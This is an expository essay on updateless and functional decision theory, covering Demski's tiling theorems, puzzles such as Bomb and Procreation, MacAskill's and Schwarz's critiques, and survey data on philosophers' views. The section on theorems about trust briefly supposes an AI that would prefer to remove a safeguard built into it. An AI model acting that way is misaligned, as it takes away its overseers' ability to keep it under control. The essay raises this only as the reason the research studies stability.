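Values of this kind cause trouble when agents can be copied. Suppose an agent knows that it will soon be copied, and that copy 1 will then choose between $10 for itself and $100 for copy 2. Before the copying, the agent regards both copies as its future self, so it wants copy 1 to choose the $100. After the copying, copy 1 cares only about itself and takes the $10. The original agent foresees this and would change its values if it could, so its values are not reflectively consistent.

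In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai considered three ways an agent might be selfish. Its utility might depend on its own perceptions. It might have a fixed utility function over the world that contains, from its creation, a detailed description of the individual to favor. Or it might begin by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one. The first and third kinds of agent refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The third, for example, stops caring about the people in the heads world as soon as it sees tails. The second kind is stable, but humans don't fit it because they aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains.

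Defenders of UDT could reply that people should give up values that make them want to rewrite themselves, but the difficulty isn't limited to ordinary selfishness. Someone who turns Omega down may care about everyone in the actual world and about nobody in the world where the coin fell the other way. "Actual" here means "the one I am in", so this preference also refers to the person who holds it. She can agree that before the toss she would have signed a contract to pay, and point out that she didn't sign one. If her values are legitimate, UDT hasn't shown that she is making a mistake. It has solved the mugging only for agents that care equally about both worlds.

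The point matters for AI because a machine built to follow a reflectively consistent theory would never choose to abandon it. Researchers had looked for this stability. Dai has written that he does not endorse building UDT into AIs on those terms, and that if he comes to follow it himself, it should be because his best understanding of philosophy at the time supports it.

### Theorems about trust

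Whether UDT is reflectively consistent was an open question for fifteen years. As late as 2024, a participant in the discussion of *In defense of open minded UDT* knew of no theorem that showed it. Demski and colleagues proved several such theorems the following year. They call an agent's properties "tiling" if the agent has no motive to change them in itself or its successors, by analogy with a tile repeated across a floor. They study tiling because a safeguard in an AI is of limited use if the AI would prefer to remove it.

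In a fair world, where an agent's rewards depend only on its outward behavior, a UDT1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes only a few lines, because for any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behavior but leaves the agent's code alone, and the two have the same expected utility. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because UDT1.1 settles everything in one enormous calculation, so the agent never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict.

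UDT1 chooses one action at a time, so it is a better model of trust, but its coordination failures can give it a reason to turn itself into UDT1.1. One theorem rules out those failures by assumption, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. In a more ambitious theorem, the agent knows that its successor will follow UDT1 but not what it will do. This theorem still needs strong premises. Each self-modification can change the response to only one observation, and the agent must not underestimate how good its later choice will be, even without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

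Later work loosens some of these conditions. According to *Understanding Trust project update* (2026), a second paper by Demski allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation, whereas the first treated self-modification as a separate class of actions that always work. He called it an incremental improvement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces the chess-like premise with a weaker one that allows errors as long as they average out to zero as the agent learns. Outside the forum, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) studies agents that predict worlds containing agents like themselves. Its model uses an oracle that must answer questions about predictions that depend on the oracle itself.

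In *Coherent Care* (February 2026), Demski tries to persuade colleagues who still doubt UDT. He argues that one should judge a decision procedure by putting it into a problem and seeing what happens, not by asking it for advice at a single moment. A problem may then turn out not to fit the procedure. In the smoking lesion, for instance, smoking is supposed to be evidence of the lesion, but agents that follow CDT all smoke whether or not they have the lesion, so smoking can't be evidence of it among them. Demski offers two definitions of a well-fitting problem, one that favors UDT and one that favors theories that update. He sees merit in both, and he admits that UDT has a drawback its rivals avoid, since somebody must supply its starting beliefs. He also sketches a version in which an agent may refuse the mugging because it cares about what happens in the real world.

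Abram Demski writes in his profile for MATS, a research mentoring program, that he has "de-prioritized these questions of perfecting decision theory". He now studies trust between agents that do update, where one mathematical reasoner represents human science and philosophy and another represents the progress of AI.

Dai had once expected fairly rapid progress, but by 2026, in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, he described it as "now significantly stalled". People are still writing about UDT, and 18 of the 42 posts on LessWrong's reference page date from 2024 or later. The essay Dai was answering was more optimistic, and argued that the forum had outdone academic philosophers and now had to argue about metaphysics. Demski's theorems also made progress on a question that had been open since 2009, by showing that UDT agents would keep their theory under certain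 assumptions. But they don't solve any of the seven problems on Dai's list.

### Seven problems in place of one

Dai suggested that MIRI might have interested more philosophers if it had presented this work as a discovery of new puzzles instead of a clear advance. He wrote that decision theory once had one major open problem and now has "a whole bunch more". Finding those problems could count as an achievement on the account of progress that Dellsén and colleagues defend. The pi puzzle shows that ignoring what you have seen is different from ignoring what you have calculated, though the two had looked the same. Even people who think UDT is wrong can use that distinction. The questions also have stated conditions and payoffs, so people can tell when a proposed answer fails.

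The case that the programme has stalled begins with the field's oldest dispute, over whether agents should condition on their outputs, as Dai wants, or intervene on them, as Yudkowsky wants. This closely resembles the dispute between EDT and CDT, but it concerns computations instead of physical acts. By Chalmers's measure, convergence on the big questions, there has been little progress even within a small group that agrees about most of the standard cases. A causal decision theorist could go further and argue that UDT created the new puzzles and that their growing number is therefore evidence against it.

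That charge is only partly fair. CDT agents that can bind themselves will also race to commit. Any selfish agent that expects to be copied may come into conflict with its later selves, and a CDT designer who had to write a program before learning the digit of pi would want it to pay. Logical counterfactuals, though, are a problem for people who think that an agent controls the output of a computation, and their theory is incomplete without an account of them. A causal decision theorist holds the other copy's choice fixed, and so doesn't need to imagine arithmetic coming out differently.

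Progress has also slowed. In 2009 Dai took 24 days to answer Yudkowsky's challenge about counterfactual mugging. He wrote up UDT2 in January 2011, and fifteen years later he still did not consider it a satisfying solution.

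## Functional decision theory and the objections to it

In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote up the group's ideas for philosophers, though the problem of logical counterfactuals was still open. They set the problem aside by assuming the agent already has a graph of what depends on what, just as CDT assumes the agent already knows what causes what. This assumption let them state FDT in one line.

### Choosing the output of a function

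An FDT agent treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes her beliefs and observations and returns an act. Other systems, such as a predictor with an accurate model of her, may depend on the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. In Yudkowsky's example, the displays of two calculators are related in this way because both depend on the same product. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colors are not related in this way, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

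Let P be the agent's probabilities, G her graph, x her observations and V the value of the outcome. The word "do" marks Pearl's graph surgery, which TDT also uses. Each theory picks the act a with the highest expected value, calculated as follows:

- EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)
- CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)
- FDT: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

An FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, whereas a CDT agent intervenes on her physical act. The FDT formula also omits the condition "Obs = x". Her observation determines only which output she intervenes on, because the function has a separate output for each possible observation. Under this formula, she pays in counterfactual mugging, whereas a TDT agent does not. The formula selects each output separately, as UDT1 did. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that selects a whole policy, like UDT1.1, but use the simpler one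 because they think the difference matters only when there are several agents.

In FDT's graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function's output to both the act and the prediction. FDT therefore gives the same values as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, but calculates them from the graph instead of from correlations. A CDT agent holds the prediction fixed when she supposes a different act. The FDT agent may be 99% sure that the box is full, since she knows she will take only one, but she isn't tempted to take both, because when she supposes a different output, she also supposes a different prediction.

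### Parfit's hitchhiker

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver wants $1,000 on arrival and judges with 99% accuracy whether the traveler will pay. Being left in the desert costs the traveler the equivalent of $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay because they take their arrival in town as given. An FDT agent doesn't. If the driver misjudges 1% of those who would pay and 1% of those who wouldn't, her options are worth:

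- Pay: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990
- Refuse: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

She therefore pays, and the driver usually picks her up. The driver usually leaves the other two agents behind.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Parfit's hitchhiker is the same problem as Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. In both, the agent gets something worth a million dollars only if someone predicts that she will give up a thousand after receiving it. Yet some philosophers who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that these intuitions depend on how the problem is described, since the driver has saved a life and the predictor hasn't. A causal decision theorist could reply that these philosophers want to pay the driver out of gratitude, and that they take both boxes because they owe the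 predictor nothing.

FDT agents are also hard to blackmail. Suppose a blackmailer threatens to do $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, but only if she predicts that the agent will pay. If e is the probability that she mistakenly threatens an agent who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average. An FDT agent refuses whenever e is below 0.1%, even after it has been threatened and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake and that the damage will follow.

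### Cases against both older theories

The smoking lesion had been the standard case against EDT, but Yudkowsky and Soares recommend that philosophers abandon the example, partly because, as Demski also says, smoking can't be evidence of the lesion among agents who all decide alike. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), by Ben Levinstein and Soares, uses XOR Blackmail instead. A homeowner hears a rumor of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true and writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on getting the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay.

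When an EDT agent gets the letter, she pays, because paying would be good news. It would mean that the house has no termites. She pays even if she knows her own beliefs and desires perfectly, so the tickle defence doesn't help her. But paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. If one house in a hundred has them, people who would pay on getting the letter lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000. CDT and FDT agents both refuse.

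The cases against CDT build on a story that Gibbard and Harper made famous. Death tells a man in Damascus, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man can stay or flee to Aleppo, but Death has already perfectly predicted where he will be and decided to go there. A CDT agent who expects to stay concludes that he should flee, and one who expects to flee concludes that he should stay. In a version by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, fleeing costs nothing, survival is worth $1,000, and someone offers the man a truly random coin for $1. Death cannot predict the coin, so using it gives the man a 50% chance of living, while without it he is certain to die. But a CDT agent turns the coin down because he treats Death's location as independent of his choice. Wherever he thinks Death is likely to be, at least one of staying and fleeing looks worth $500 or more, while the coin looks worth $499.

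Some causal decision theorists can reply. On James Joyce's account, deliberation ends in a tie between the two cities, so the agent needs a way to break the tie, and a method that Death can't predict is worth a dollar. Levinstein and Soares therefore add a case with no tie. In it, the man can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, and if he dies there he gets a conversation with the gods that he values at $1,501.

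| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stay in Damascus | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Climb Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities have higher payoffs than Olympus in every column, so every standard version of CDT rules out Olympus. The man then dies in one of the cities and gets nothing. An FDT agent expects Death to be wherever she goes, so she climbs Olympus and gets $500.

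Levinstein and Soares hoped that these cases would be less controversial than Newcomb's problem, but the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he knew of no case in which CDT, properly spelled out, goes wrong.

### Separating the two changes

FDT differs from CDT in two ways, and a philosopher could accept either without the other. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) separates these differences by giving each variable in a causal graph a second node for the rule that governs it. For a decision, this node is the agent's policy.

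One question is whether the agent updates. An updateful theory evaluates an act given what the agent has observed, and an updateless theory evaluates a policy without conditioning on the observation. The other question is how the agent works out what goes with her choice. She can condition on it, as in EDT, or intervene in a graph of physical causes, as in CDT, or intervene in a graph that also includes logical dependence, as in FDT. The answers combine into six theories:

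| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Psychological twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

All the updateless theories leave the thousand in the transparent case, so updatelessness determines the choice there, as it does in the hitchhiker case. Logical dependence matters for the twins. In a graph of physical causes, one twin's policy has no effect on the other's, even though both come from the same source code, so an updateless CDT agent still defects. Updateful FDT matches EDT in all three columns, but the two theories choose differently in XOR Blackmail.

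The table also suggests that updateless EDT is a less demanding way to get FDT's results. It needs only correlations, which an agent can observe, whereas nobody can say how an FDT agent would discover her graph. MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it seems to differ from FDT only in cases like the smoking lesion, which philosophers suspect are badly defined.

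### Do FDT agents end up better off?

Yudkowsky and Soares offer several arguments for leaving the thousand dollars that the agent can see. CDT and EDT agents would commit in advance to leaving it if someone warned them in time. An EDT agent would even pay for a blindfold, although information isn't supposed to make a rational agent worse off. But Yudkowsky and Soares rely mostly on a simpler claim, that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. They write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide textbooks on the correct theory from her.

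Many philosophers distrust this kind of argument. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, defends it by comparing decision theorists to medical researchers, who must decide what to test before they run a trial. In a trial of acts, which holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes adds $1,000. In a trial of decision theories, the prediction varies with the theory, and people whose theory recommends one box usually leave with $1 million, while the rest usually leave with $1,000. Greene favors testing theories, because it would be odd for rationality to be a handicap once the trial has equalized everyone's beliefs, abilities and luck. The comparison clarifies what the two sides disagree about, but a causal decision theorist can answer that she wants to know what to do now, which only a trial of acts would show.

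Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, objected that its comparison of payoffs is unfair. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent are both already facing blackmail and could escape ruin by paying $1, the CDT agent pays, while the FDT agent refuses and is ruined. Likewise, anyone who can see a million dollars in a transparent box gets more by taking both boxes. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how rarely they face blackmail and how often they see a full box. An engineer deciding what kind of agent to build could reasonably count this, but Schwarz doesn't think it settles what an agent should do.

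A commenter replied that if the predictor is perfect, an FDT agent never receives the letter, and if the predictor is only good, she receives it so rarely that she still does better overall. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across many decision problems, however the agent got into them, but admitted that he couldn't prove this was the better test. He also pointed out that an engineer could keep CDT and change the agent's goals instead. A CDT agent that is too proud to pay blackmailers will refuse, and one that cares about its twin will cooperate. This is a good answer for someone free to choose an agent's goals, but it doesn't settle which theory best serves a given set of goals.

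Nobody expects one decision theory to do best in every problem, since a demon could kill anyone who follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the dilemma at hand. They admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Someone could keep a copy of an FDT agent and punish anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment would depend only on behavior, but FDT agents would always lose. Greene would exclude problems whose rewards refer essentially to the theory an agent uses. This wouldn't exclude Newcomb's problem, because the predictor cares only about which boxes the agent takes. Schwarz replies that causal decision theorists can call Newcomb's problem unfair too, since the outcome also depends on the contents of a box that the agent can't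 control.

Levinstein and Soares don't treat every average payoff as evidence either. In a case called Murder Lesion, a citizen can shoot a despot. One person in five has a brain lesion that raises their chance of shooting from 10% to 80% and guarantees that they miss. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. Two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so shooters lose about 17 on average. Levinstein and Soares nevertheless conclude that an FDT agent should shoot on at least one natural reading of the case. If her own reasoning settles whether she shoots, her chance of having the lesion is still 20% and her expected gain from shooting is 2. They attribute the shooters' losses to factors outside FDT's control, much as two-boxers in Newcomb's problem explain the empty box.

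The philosopher William MacAskill argued in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that the success argument rests on confusing two questions. CDT and EDT are standards for judging acts, whereas someone who asks what a daughter should follow is looking for a useful procedure, and the answer depends on the world she lives in. Topper's *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) had FDT compete with other theories in a simulation, but such a contest can only measure success in the environment the programmer chose. MacAskill proposed applying CDT to everything, including characters and rules. On this view, it can be right to defect against a twin and also right to be the sort of person who cooperates.

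Demski replied that the levels should agree, because the best procedure should lead to the best policy and the best policy to the best acts. He added that CDT and EDT would often recommend choosing FDT over themselves for later problems, while FDT recommends itself. The claim about CDT is a little too strong, because the successor CDT would choose still two-boxes if the prediction was made before that choice.

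### Procreation

An FDT agent supposes that her function has a different output wherever anyone computes it, including in other people. In a counterexample Schwarz based on this, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather be miserable than not exist.

Suppose he values a childless life at 100, a miserable life with children at 60 and never existing at 0. He also thinks he would have had a 50% chance of existing if FDT had recommended against children. Under FDT, having children is then worth 60 and not having them is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50, so he has children. A CDT agent in his position notices that he already exists, stays childless and gets 100.

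The case depends on both of the ways FDT differs from CDT. An agent who updated would take his own existence as given, and an agent who considered only physical causes would not think that his choice affected his father's.

One commenter answered that the story is impossible. If the father faced exactly the same choice, so did the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason to have children and therefore had none. Schwarz replied that he had not meant the connection between the generations to be certain, so there is no contradiction. A better defence is that the case stipulates a father who followed FDT. A matching test of CDT would give the agent a father who followed CDT, and most such fathers would have stayed childless. CDT looks better only because the comparison leaves out the sons who were never born.

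Greene's account does not support that defence, however, because it holds that a trial tests a decision theory only if adopting the theory could causally affect the result. When the crucial event happened before the agent was born, the trial instead tests whatever produced the agent. Someone who accepts Greene's version of the success argument can therefore one-box in ordinary cases without accepting FDT's verdict on Procreation.

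### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known objection begins with a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain what each option would give her should take the best one. In his example, the agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. The predictor errs once in 10²⁴ cases. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right, so the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

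CDT and EDT agents both pay the $100. An FDT agent reasons that if her function returned "Left" on seeing the bomb, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty. If her life is worth L dollars to her, the expected costs are:

- Left: 10⁻²⁴ × L
- Right: $100

Left has the lower expected cost unless her life is worth more than $10²⁶, so she takes Left even though she can see the bomb in it. The calculation has the same form as the one for blackmail, but the predictor is much more reliable and the result of a failed prediction is much worse. MacAskill considers this recommendation far less plausible than anything CDT or EDT implies.

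Demski defended taking Left in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He argued that a choice should be judged by the probabilities stated in the problem, which imply that an agent who would take Left almost never meets a bomb. On this view, objecting to the rare exception is like complaining about a bet at excellent odds because it happened to lose. He also thought that anyone posing a decision problem should say how agents would predictably get into it.

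MacAskill had objected that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. For example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found that she liked hummus better would have to keep choosing avocado. Demski answered that the best policy by the person's original probabilities is to choose whichever she turns out to like. This reply handles the sandwich example but not the bomb case. The comparison with gambling is also weaker than it looks, because a gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, while the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. Demski's defence works for people who already think the agent should act on the policy she would have chosen beforehand, which is what MacAskill denies.

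Another commenter noticed that MacAskill never says what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, it would have taken Left, so a bomb means that the predictor made a mistake. The agent's response to a visible bomb then had no effect on the prediction, and an updateless agent takes Right. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. A selfish agent would take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real and her choice doesn't matter to her if she is the simulation. UDT can't express that kind of selfishness. The commenter thought this could be a fault in a theory for human beings, but not in one for machines that designers can build without selfish values.

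Bomb is an objection to updatelessness, so it applies to updateless EDT as well as to FDT. It doesn't apply to someone who, in Newcomb's problem, takes one box when the box is closed and both when she can see inside.

### What counts as running the same function

MacAskill also questioned whether there is any fact about which systems compute the agent's function. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and the reverse. If the sign marks negative numbers there, as it does here, the two machines compute different functions, but if it marks positive numbers, they compute the same function in different notation. The foreign calculator is physically identical in both cases. So whether a predictor runs the agent's function, and therefore whether she should take one box, may depend on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's outputs.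 If the interpretation is loose enough, some part of the American economy might happen to match her function, and she would then have to suppose that the economy changes along with her choice.

Demski called this a big challenge, but replied that he needed facts about computation anyway. For instance, he thinks suffering depends on which computation is running, so he needs such facts to say which organisms are suffering. His reply gives people who share his view of the mind a reason to expect an answer, but it doesn't supply one.

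Even a clear answer would leave out many predictors. A predictor could do better than chance by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, without modeling anyone's reasoning. On the natural reading, FDT then recommends taking two boxes. *Cheating Death in Damascus* accepts this for a predictor who goes only by eye color. MacAskill replied that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. He also thought it implausible that gradually making a physical process more like a predictor should at some point change the right choice. Demski answered that every theory of expected utility has such thresholds, because a tiny change can always reverse the ranking of two nearly equal options.

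Schwarz asked why the agent should suppose anything impossible. She could suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which is possible, instead of supposing that a mathematical function has an output it doesn't have. He also doubted that FDT could borrow Joyce's representation theorem, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. The theorem assumes that supposing an act makes the act certain. But when an FDT agent supposes that she refuses blackmail, she mostly imagines that no letter comes and she has nothing to refuse.

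Yudkowsky and Soares consider and reject a variant close to Schwarz's suggestion, in which the agent imagines having a different decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor modeled the function the agent actually has. To get the million, the agent must imagine that the prediction changes along with her function, so she still needs an account of what else would change.

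## Whether academic philosophers accept the results

Nobody disputes the theorems about proof-searching programs. MacAskill and Schwarz are only two critics of FDT, but hardly any specialists in decision theory seem to accept it, and most reject the answer to Newcomb's problem that it shares with EDT. How much this disagreement counts against FDT depends on the specialists' reasons.

### One-boxing in the surveys

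The best figures come from two surveys by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. In 2009, 31% of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned toward taking two boxes, and 21% accepted or leaned toward taking one. The remaining 47% included people who skipped the question or didn't know the puzzle well enough to answer. The 2020 survey covered many more departments and counted those people separately. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* lists 714 of the 1,785 respondents in that group. Of the other 1,071, 39% favored two boxes and 31% favored one.

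A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, gives separate figures for specialists in decision theory and for departments like those in the first survey:

| Group in 2020 | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| All decision theorists | 48 | 21% | 73% |
| Philosophers in departments like those of 2009 | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| Decision theorists in those departments | 22 | 23% | 73% |

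Philosophers' answers barely changed between the 2009 and 2020 surveys, although Yudkowsky's paper on TDT and both papers on FDT appeared in between. Among philosophers who chose a side, 40% chose one box in 2009, and 39% did in the comparable departments in 2020. The overall figures for one-boxing, 21% and 31%, are not directly comparable because the two surveys counted different people in different ways.

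As far as anyone can tell, even most one-boxers don't support FDT. The survey had no question about FDT, and EDT also recommends taking one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* calls EDT the most prominent justification for one-boxing in the philosophical literature and lists FDT in a footnote among the alternatives. Anyone who accepts FDT should take one box in the standard puzzle, so the number of one-boxers is a rough upper limit on its support. About ten of the 48 specialists were one-boxers.

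People outside philosophy have usually favored one box. When *Scientific American* asked readers for their choices in 1974, 483 of 652 chose one box. So did 17 of 19 participants in a 1979 experiment and 26 of 40 in a 1992 one. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports two further studies. The first found a majority for one box. The second took more care to rule out the idea that a choice can change the earlier prediction, and found a majority for two. Some ordinary one-boxers may therefore be assuming a kind of backward causation, which FDT doesn't involve.

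Two-boxing is equally weak evidence of which decision theory a person holds. Joyce distinguishes between wanting to learn that you chose an option and wanting to choose it. A causal decision theorist who had forgotten her choice would be delighted to learn that she took one box, because she would then almost certainly be rich, yet she thinks she should take two. The non-philosophers who took two boxes didn't make this distinction.

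It is harder to say why specialists favor two boxes so heavily. The LessWrong post, which calls them "astonishingly wrong", suggests that exposure to analytic philosophy pushes people toward two-boxing. In the comparable departments, only aesthetics (14 respondents) and ancient philosophy (17) leaned toward one box. But the experiments also fit an explanation more favorable to the specialists, that people move toward two boxes as they come to see that their choice can't affect the prediction.

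### Two papers, two outcomes

Yudkowsky and Soares sent their paper on FDT to a philosophy journal. Schwarz, one of its referees, advised the editors to let them resubmit it after major revisions. The paper had already been through one round of revision and still had serious problems, so the editors rejected it. Schwarz thought a few more rounds of revision could have made it publishable, and pointed out that highly ranked philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions.

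Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong, but he did not advise against publication for that reason, since published papers rarely convince him either. He considered whether the paper made a significant point, explained it clearly, placed it correctly in the existing literature and supported it with coherent arguments, and he thought it did only the first.

Schwarz's main complaint about clarity was that Yudkowsky and Soares switched between supposing that the agent takes only the right-hand box and supposing that FDT recommends taking only that box. Suppose the agent can see that the box is empty. If she took it, she would get an empty box, in the ordinary sense of the words. If FDT had recommended taking it, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and put a million dollars inside. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes wrote as though the million followed from her taking the box. Schwarz advised them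 to drop all such claims and state the theory entirely in terms of what FDT recommends.

He also faulted them for leaving out closely related theories by David Gauthier and Justin Fisher, and for criticizing Pearl's version of CDT while ignoring nearly all the more detailed versions. The version of the paper now online does name Gauthier as a forerunner.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, appeared in 2020 in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's leading journals. This shows that a case for FDT can meet professional standards, but publication isn't endorsement, and Levinstein himself doesn't accept FDT. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog first wrote that Levinstein was the only academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, then corrected the number to zero. That is one hostile writer's impression, not a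 survey, though the blogger has argued about the theory with a great many of its supporters.

Academics now cite FDT. The footnote on non-philosophers' intuitions credits it to the two papers above and a 2020 paper by Greene and Levinstein. This recognition is modest, since the footnote lists FDT as one of several known reasons for one-boxing.

### What philosophers already had

The other theories in that footnote include four older or independent proposals that share something with UDT.

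According to Edward McClennen's 1990 theory of resolute choice, a rational agent carries out a good plan even when breaking it would serve her better at the time. A resolute hitchhiker who plans to pay the driver will pay on reaching town. Sylvester Kollin, who has written on updatelessness, describes the theory as requiring that an agent rank the plans in an unfolding problem as she would if she had to pick one at the outset, and that her favorite plan not change along the way. The theory is looser than UDT because it doesn't require her to rank the plans by expected utility under her original probabilities. It is also unclear what the theory implies for the agent in counterfactual mugging, who hears of the game only after the coin has landed and so never made a plan.

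Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) counts a disposition as rational if someone who has it can expect her choices to bring her at least as much utility as they would under any other disposition. Like FDT, his theory was meant to show that people can rationally cooperate and keep bargains. He did not offer a general account of how a prediction depends on a disposition, or of what happens when two machines run the same program. His theory also depends on the claim that acting on a rational disposition is itself rational. Derek Parfit argued that this is not always true, because it can be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally.

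Christopher Meacham came closest with his cohesive decision theory, published in 2010. It tells an agent to do what she would earlier have bound herself to do, so she pays in counterfactual mugging. Dai and Kollin both identify its causal and evidential versions with updateless CDT and updateless EDT. The theory doesn't treat the agent as a computation, so an agent who follows the causal version defects against a psychological twin. Meacham used the theory mainly to rebut the claim that every decision rule brings disaster to agents who can't bind themselves, and he discussed its wider interest in a footnote.

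Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that causal decision theorists should take one box. In his models, the agent represents how her acts arise from her own beliefs, desires and intentions, and the prediction can depend on these. His approach resembles FDT in connecting the prediction to the agent's reasoning, but he did not propose that agents stop updating.

| Theory | Does the agent choose from an earlier standpoint? | What connects the prediction to the choice? |
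|---|---|---|
| McClennen | Yes, if she made a plan | No specific account |
| Gauthier | Yes, through her disposition | Other people's knowledge of her disposition |
| Meacham | Yes | Causes or correlations |
| Spohn | No | Her state of mind |
| UDT | Yes | The computation she runs |

Dai and Kollin argued about these works. Dai had written on LessWrong that it was curious that academics had neither taken up nor rediscovered any of his ideas. "Clearly academia has some blind spots, but how big?" he asked. Kollin answered that philosophers had discussed resolute choice for decades, and that it has its own section in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's introduction to dynamic choice. Another commenter suggested that academics might ask how big LessWrong's blind spots were, and Kollin thought this was fair.

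Dai replied that the pieces had existed separately but nobody had put them together. He argued that Levinstein and Soares had searched the literature and would have told him if they had found UDT there, and that their referees had not made them use an older theory's name. He thought he had once come across Meacham's and Spohn's papers and forgotten them. He agreed that cohesive decision theory seemed equivalent to updateless EDT or CDT.

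Dai's defence holds for the combination, since nobody in the exchange named an earlier theory with both parts, but it doesn't hold for updatelessness alone. Meacham's journal received his article in 2008, before Nesov posted counterfactual mugging or Dai posted UDT. Meacham's theory already implied the answer that LessWrong celebrated as the solution to an open problem.

Kollin also asked why philosophers should care about this combination when decision theory contains so many other questions. Dai said that LessWrong had been excited by it and then increasingly puzzled, and that he had expected at least some academics to react the same way. But when Kollin read Dai's list of seven open problems, he didn't understand some, thought others were misguided, and saw obvious answers to the rest, which made him suspect that he was missing something. He hadn't yet read all the posts behind the list.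 His reaction suggests that the problems seem pressing mainly to people who already share the assumptions behind them.

### Whether better writing would have helped

On the *80,000 Hours* podcast, the philosopher Hilary Greaves explained the lack of interest by saying that nobody had written up functional, timeless or updateless decision theory with the precision that is normal in work on CDT and EDT. She couldn't tell whether there was a real competitor to those theories or "just some intriguing ideas" that might one day lead to one.

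Supporters have conceded much of this. Dai never published an academic paper on UDT, partly because he dislikes writing them. A defender of FDT admitted that the AI researchers who developed it knew the philosophical literature less well, and that MIRI had not put much effort into talking to philosophers. Kollin added that nobody had clearly explained the difference between FDT and UDT.

Poor exposition is a good explanation for the rejection of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, but a weaker one for why philosophers don't accept the theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* had an academic philosopher as co-author and passed peer review at a leading journal, yet it doesn't seem to have won converts. Greaves's complaint is also about more than style, because FDT still has no general account of logical counterfactuals, and better writing wouldn't supply one. Dai's assessment is close to hers. He told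 Kollin that he had been unable to find a rigorous version of UDT without serious open problems, and that he saw it more as a promising direction to explore than as a good decision theory.

### Judging acts and designing agents

MacAskill charges FDT's defenders with confusing the question of which acts are rational with the question of how to design an agent. The disagreement may also arise because academic decision theorists mostly want to answer the first question, while many alignment researchers want to answer the second.

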